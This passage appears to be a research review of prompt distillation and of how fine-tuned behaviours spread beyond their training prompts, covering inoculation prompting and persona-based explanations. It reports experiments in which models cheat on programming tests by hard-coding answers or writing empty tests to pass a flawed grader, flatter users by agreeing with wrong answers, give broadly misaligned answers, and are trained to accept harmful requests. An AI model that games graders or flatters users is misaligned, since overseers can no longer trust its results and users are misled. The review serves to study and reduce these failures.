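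In tool-call experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a teacher with the reference answer in its context had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model, compared with 1.26 for an ordinarily fine-tuned model. They also trained one model on three skills in turn. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill got worse once training on the next began, while their on-policy method, SDFT, preserved all three.

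SDFT has trouble teaching a model entirely new facts. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) trained three models on news published after their original training. Ordinary fine-tuning brought accuracy to between 35.5% and 48.3%, but SDFT reached only 5.8% to 10.3%. The student's own answers were mostly wrong at first, so the teacher was mostly scoring wrong answers.

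The proposed remedy, Gold-Conditioned Distillation, trains the student on the reference answer instead of an answer the student wrote. At each position, both copies of the model have the reference answer up to that point, but the teacher also has the whole answer in its context. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. The teacher still gives some probability to reasonable alternatives, such as "mass" where the reference has "weight". In a sample of positions where the teacher was uncertain, ordinary fine-tuning raised the reference token's probability to 0.94 on average, compared with 0.86 for Gold-Conditioned Distillation.

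This worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the news, scoring 38.0% to 45.8%, and slightly better on tool use and science, by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average. The effect on forgetting was small. After training on tool use, the average over five general benchmarks was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in all four models, but by less than one point. After training on news, it was higher in two of three models. Models trained with SDFT usually forgot the least, but they had often learned the least too.

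All three methods used the same learning rate for a given model, which may have put SDFT at a disadvantage. SDFT lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on the new tasks from 48.0% to 41.4%, whereas Jin and colleagues found that it helped Qwen2.5-7B.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) puts new facts, rather than reference answers, in the teacher's context. Its method, DiSC, splits a document at a sentence boundary. The teacher predicts the next sentence after reading everything before it, and the student learns to give the same probabilities without that earlier text. Neither copy of the model has to generate text, unlike in the methods that train a model on inferences it has drawn in context.

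They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 invented news articles and tested it on the news, on following instructions and on hard mathematics:

| Training | News | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate chosen to learn the most | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% |
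| DiSC, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 44.2% | 77.7% | 44.3% |

The third row is a fairer comparison for DiSC than the second, because changing the learning rate prevents much of the forgetting even without distillation. Compared with the third row, DiSC learned more of the news with about the same amount of forgetting. At the highest learning rate tested, the model's ability to follow instructions also fell less with DiSC than with ordinary fine-tuning, by 8.4 points instead of 14.9.

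Instruction following, mathematics and programming declined most, the same skills that had improved most when the developers turned their base models into assistants. Fine-tuning on raw documents seems to move a model part of the way back to its base version.

### Putting the prompt back

If training has fully taught a model to behave as it does with a prompt, adding the prompt again should change nothing. *When Context Returns* (2026) tests this for on-policy distillation in 14 combinations of model and task. In eight of them, adding the prompt back lowered accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones. In some others, the prompt still helped, which suggests that the model had learned only part of its effect.

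The drops show that the trained student is not equivalent to the prompted model. The student may still have learned the prompt's content. It was trained only without the prompt, so adding the prompt gave it a new kind of input. A developer who leaves an old system prompt in place after distilling it could get worse results than with the prompt or the distillation alone.

### Costs and later changes

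In a training run like Ye and colleagues', the teacher would process the eight film-review examples 6,400 times, instead of once for each of a million calls. But the student would also have to generate 6,400 answers, which is slow when the answers are long. In Jin and colleagues' tests, one version of on-policy distillation took about 100 minutes, compared with 22 for ordinary fine-tuning. DiSC and Gold-Conditioned Distillation avoid this generation step, and *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) presents another way to make training more efficient.

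The developer also loses a prompt that people can read and edit. Changing one line of a system prompt takes seconds, and different customers can have different versions. Once the prompt has been distilled into the weights, changing that line means running distillation again and checking that the old behaviour has gone.

Snell and colleagues tested whether a second round of distillation can replace the first. They taught a model to perform one of four tasks according to a number in its prompt, then swapped the numbers and distilled again. When each number appeared in training only with inputs for its own task, the model scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, so it was mostly recognising the task from the input rather than from the number. When each number appeared with a mix of inputs, the model scored 70% with the right number and 16% with a wrong one. A second round can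 therefore replace an old instruction with a new one, but only if the training data require the model to tell the instructions apart.

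## Fine-tuning with a prompt in place

ChatGPT users could once choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt described the model as a playful and wise AI mentor. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded responses that suited this personality. The reward also happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins, and the habit of using them spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt (OpenAI, *Where the goblins came from*, 2026).

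When OpenAI compared responses to the same task, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of datasets. The company applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt. But as creature mentions rose in responses with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it.

Training can increase a behaviour by the same proportion with and without a prompt and still leave it much more common with the prompt. If the behaviour rises from 5% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.05% to 0.1% without it, it doubles in both cases but remains 100 times as common with the prompt. The gap was also large for ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. Nerdy conversations made up 2.5% of its responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as the average response elsewhere.

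Mentions of goblins probably also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because OpenAI reuses models' outputs as training examples. It found many mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding agent.

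### The same code with a different request

More harmful behaviour can spread too. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment and its control, in which the answers contained the same insecure code but the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course.

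Models trained on the control data did not misbehave broadly. Since the target text was the same, the difference must have come from the requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that insecure code looks malicious when nobody asked for it, while a teacher's request gives the model a harmless reason to write it.

The control did not remove the problem completely. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same teaching data and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the questions included a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same note, so the note alone was not the cause. GPT-4o was much less affected, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

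### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then leaves it out when using the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that prompt, often in capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

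Tan and colleagues think this works because the prompt makes the trait less surprising. Words that already have a high probability produce only small gradients, so once the prompt has made Spanish likely, training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. Capital letters are still unlikely, so the model still learns to use them.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal version of this idea. For an instruction s, a question x and a response y, the instruction's contribution is

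log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x)

and training only has to make up the rest of the increase in log-probability.

The meaning of the prompt matters more than its wording. When fine-tuning on the insecure code, Tan and colleagues removed almost all of the broad misalignment by adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", although the model still learned to write insecure code. Telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not.

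They also taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then suppressed Spanish about as well as a prompt that named the language. "You are Alice" was less effective at suppressing capitals.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tests the method on other kinds of data. The researchers trained Qwen2-7B on programs that cheat by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. Asking for such programs in the training prompts made the model cheat less and solve more problems when later used without that request. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write C#, were much less effective. In four of five cases, prompts that produced more of the unwanted trait before fine-tuning also tended to suppress it better when used in training, with correlations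 from 0.57 to 0.90.

This means the developer has to know about the trait in advance and find a prompt that produces it. Small changes in wording can matter. The training prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at stopping a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful advice often fail to produce it, possibly because the model refuses.

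### Prompts that bring the trait back

An inoculated model can still show the trait it was inoculated against when given other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues used the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt to inoculate GPT-4.1 against the effects of insecure code. The model later gave misaligned answers even when the system prompt said "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model did not.

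In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in the same answer format as the 90 examples, the model said Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" brought this close to zero in most runs, but the rate rose to almost 100% when they put that prompt back. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made the model answer "Hitler" again in some runs. When they trained with a different inoculation prompt, only prompts very similar to it had this effect.

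An inoculation prompt becomes a weaker trigger for misalignment when the model trains on its own answers. GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers to trivia questions, then tested on other questions with the inoculation prompt put back. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Reasoning traces also seem to help. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time after training with traces, and 6.3% after training on the same answers without them.

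Both conditions are common in reinforcement learning, which may help explain why inoculation has worked better there. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced broad misalignment by 75–90% and has started using it to train Claude. But Anthropic did not run its tests with the inoculation prompt put back. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes pairing examples that lack the unwanted trait with neutral, unrelated or opposite prompts, so that fewer prompts trigger it.

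### Distance from the default persona

Inoculation depends on a prompt that describes the trait, but most training prompts don't describe one. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to predict how far a behaviour trained under any given prompt will spread beyond it. They propose that a model's default persona also influences how it behaves when a prompt gives it another persona. If so, training under a persona close to the default would also change the default, and the behaviour would spread widely. Training under a more distant persona would mostly affect that persona.

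In one study, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to mention goblins, write shorter reasoning, agree with users' wrong answers or cheat on programming tests. For each behaviour, they trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts, including ones for a helpful assistant, a merchant and an amnesiac. They then tested the resulting 120 models under many prompts.

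They measured the narrowness of each model's behaviour as

Δ = B(training prompt) − average B(other prompts)

where B is how often the behaviour appears. They left out test prompts that asked for the behaviour. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 60% of responses with its training prompt and in 5%, 10% and 15% with three others. The average of the others is 10%, so the narrowness is 50 points. If the other rates were 50%, 55% and 60%, it would be 5. A low value means that the behaviour has spread only if the model learned it well, because rates of 4% and 2% also give a low value.

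Before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues ran 10,000 web texts through the model with each prompt and averaged the activations at the last input token. They then measured how far each average was from the one with no system prompt, using 1 minus the cosine similarity in the middle layers. This distance had an average correlation with narrowness of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. (The paper's abstract says "similarity", but the results show that behaviours spread less from prompts that were further from the default.)

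The correlation of 0.72 accounts for only about half of the variance, and the correlation of 0.59 for about a third. The strength of the correlations also varied between behaviours. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank training prompts, not to estimate how far a behaviour will spread.

One of the training prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When the model learned to mention goblins under it, the narrowness was 61.9 points, so the mentions were much rarer with other prompts. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, because narrowness is an absolute difference and OpenAI reported a proportional rise. In the earlier example, both rates doubled, to 10% and 0.1%, but the narrowness would still be 9.9 points, close to the maximum of 10 for a 10% rate.

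### Which tokens the behaviour depends on

Zhao and colleagues also replaced a trained model's activations at one layer with those of the untrained model, either at the system prompt or at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation. When a model's goblin mentions were confined to its training prompt, replacing activations at the system prompt reduced the mentions substantially, while replacing them at the start of the assistant's turn had little effect. The pattern was reversed in the model trained as a helpful assistant, which also mentioned goblins under many other prompts.

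They suggest that the marker carries the default persona and the system prompt carries the local one. The experiment shows which tokens each model's behaviour depended on. But a behaviour that appears only with a certain prompt has to depend on that prompt's tokens somehow, so most other explanations would predict a similar result.

### Two rounds of training

Earlier training can make a later behaviour spread further. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to agree with wrong answers under another prompt. The second behaviour's narrowness was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the first round of training.

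When both rounds taught goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8, partly because the model already mentioned goblins in 46.4% of responses under the other prompts after the first round. The second round raised that share to 68.0%. The second round alone produced only 0.4%, so the first round helped the second round's effect spread to the other prompts. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, since commercial models go through many rounds of training.

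Another experiment changed the distance more directly. Zhao and colleagues trained the model to respond under the nerdy mentor prompt as it would with no system prompt, which is context distillation in reverse. They then taught it new behaviours under the mentor prompt. They also tried other personas as the target, and ran a control that trained an unrelated persona, called Echo:

| First round of training | Mentor's distance from default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, agreeing with wrong answers | Narrowness, cheating on tests |
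|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor responds like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor responds like the amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Echo responds like the amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the default made all three behaviours spread further, as the theory predicts. The distance fell by 94%, while the narrowness of goblin mentions fell by only 17%. In the control, the distance hardly changed, but agreement with wrong answers still became less narrow.

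The second row also has a simpler explanation. A model trained to respond as if the mentor prompt weren't there has learned to ignore that prompt, so it would be hard to train it to behave in a way that depends on the prompt, whether or not it has a shared persona.

### Keeping a behaviour with its prompt

To stop a behaviour from spreading, Zhao and colleagues add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. They call this persona-preserving regularisation:

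loss = task loss with the training prompt + D(original model ‖ trained model) with no system prompt

D is the KL divergence, so the penalty is zero if, without a system prompt, the model responds as it originally did.

They tested the penalty on behaviours that Qwen3-4B learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which usually spread widely to other prompts. Without the penalty, the model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses with the training prompt and 39.4% with other prompts. With the penalty, these rates were 61.0% and 4.5%. The penalty also reduced the rate of cheating on programming tests under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly.

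The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, but it also protected the model's behaviour as a merchant, a noir detective and many other characters. This may be the best evidence for a shared default.

Another possible explanation is that the model learned from the contrast between prompts. The penalty trains the model to show the behaviour under one prompt and not under another, and it may then treat every unfamiliar prompt like the second. Mixing the original model's own responses into the training data worked about as well, which fits this explanation. Applying the penalty under a distant persona instead of the default would help to distinguish this explanation from the persona theory, which predicts that other prompts would be less protected.

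Zhao and colleagues also used the penalty in reinforcement learning, with a flawed grader that let Qwen3-4B pass by writing its own empty test. These are the ranges over four system prompts, one of which told the model not to cheat:

| Method | Problems solved | Responses that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.3–43.3% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 43.3–45.4% | 41.8–54.7% |
| Standard KL penalty | 38.9–42.0% | 0% |
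| Inoculation prompting | 37.8–40.0% | 23.3–45.1% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 42.7–45.1% | 0–0.2% |

The new penalty clearly reduced cheating. Its accuracy advantage over the standard penalty is less certain, because accuracy often varied by several points between training runs.

The result is useful in practice but doesn't test the persona theory well. The theory predicts that the model will still cheat under the training prompt, but cheating disappeared there too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made cheating so rare that the model seldom had a chance to be rewarded for it.

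### Prompts that oppose or support the training

A prompt and fine-tuning can also push a model in opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, then tested it with one prompt that told it to refuse them and another that told it to accept everything. These are the shares of harmful requests accepted:

| Model | No system prompt | Told to refuse | Told to accept |
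|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Fine-tuned to accept | 100% | 26.2% | 100% |

The prompt and the training each limited the other's effect. The prompt to refuse stopped the fine-tuned model from accepting most harmful requests. The original model still refused about a quarter of them when told to accept, because of its safety training. Both prompts asked for a single word, "ACCEPT" or "REFUSE", so the test measured the model's stated decision and not whether it would give harmful help.

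Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that the default persona persists under other prompts. The same result would also occur if training and the prompt each simply made one of the two words more or less likely.

An opposing prompt can also fail completely. After ordinary reinforcement learning with the flawed grader, the model cheated in 53.6% of responses when told not to, about as often as it did with its training prompt.

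A prompt that supports the training may not need to be present during it. For *LEGALMIDM* (2026), Jang, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a Korean model with 11.5 billion weights on legal and general tasks, with or without a system prompt that described it as a legal adviser. They then asked it 117 questions about its identity with the system prompt in place. The model gave the right name 78.6% of the time when trained without the prompt and 73.5% when trained with it.

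The difference is only six questions, which could easily be due to chance. Scores on legal tasks were almost the same for both versions, and slightly higher when the system prompt was absent during use. The study therefore suggests that developers can leave such a prompt out of training without losing much, but not that leaving it out is better.

### Predicting the spread to other subjects

A behaviour can spread to new subjects as well as new prompts. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe advice or flatter users excessively. They compared how often the behaviour appeared on the training subject, such as medicine, and on other subjects, such as home repairs.

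The two rates fell close to a straight line after a probit transform, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If z is the transformed rate, then

z(other subject) ≈ α + β z(training subject)

For instance, with α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a rate of 84% on medical questions predicts 54% on home repairs, and a rate of 50% predicts 31%.

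For each of 14 pairs of subjects, a single line explained at least 90% of the variance across all five models. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a model out of the fit, the line was less accurate for that model, typically explaining 67% of the variance for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery.

Changing the learning rate, training length or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved models along the same line, so these changes reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the behaviour. Training only the last three layers changed the line for unsafe advice. For spread from medicine to home repairs, β was 0.37 with only the last three layers trained and 0.63 with only the first three. The choice of layers made little difference for flattery.

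Before testing every subject, a developer could use such a line to estimate how far unsafe advice will spread. But the line is not strong evidence for a shared persona, because earlier researchers found similar lines for the accuracy of ordinary classifiers. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the subject of the questions, so their results don't test Zhao and colleagues' prediction about system prompts.

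### Whether personas are needed to explain the results

The simplest alternative is that a behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training prompt. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, using inoculated Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They compared the prompts' text and the activations each prompt produced just before the model answered.

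Similarity in activations predicted which prompts would bring back misaligned answers better than similarity in text did, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 for the two models, compared with 0.67 and 0.51. For writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 with activations but slightly negative with text, which makes sense because a prompt that forbids capitals is worded much like one that asks for them.

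Similar activations might be enough to explain the results, but similar wording is not. Part of the correlation may only reflect that some prompts ask for the trait, which would produce both similar activations and more of the trait. Kwon and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations changes the behaviour.

The correlation that Zhao and colleagues found could also arise without any hierarchy of personas, if behaviour spreads more between similar prompts. Suppose the default is at (0, 0) on a map of prompts and four test personas are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A training prompt at (0.1, 0) is about 1.0 from the test personas on average, and one at (2, 0) is about 2.1 from them, so behaviour trained with the first prompt would spread more. Zhao and colleagues could check this with their existing data by testing whether the distance between the training and test prompts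 predicts the spread better than the training prompt's distance from the default.

Distance from the default also can't explain Tan and colleagues' experiment with Spanish and capitals. The model learned both habits under the same prompt, so the distance was the same for both, yet the Spanish stayed with that prompt and the capitals spread beyond it. This result fits much better with the idea that training changes behaviour the prompt hasn't already made likely. But that idea doesn't explain why goblin mentions stayed mostly with the nerdy mentor prompt, which doesn't ask for goblins.

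A shared persona may still be part of the explanation. Nadaf found that fine-tuning on bad advice uses activations that a persona prompt can also produce. This supports the idea that fine-tuning can act on existing personas, but not the idea that the default sits above the others. Before fine-tuning, it seems worth measuring both how far a possible training prompt is from the default and how strongly it already produces the behaviour.
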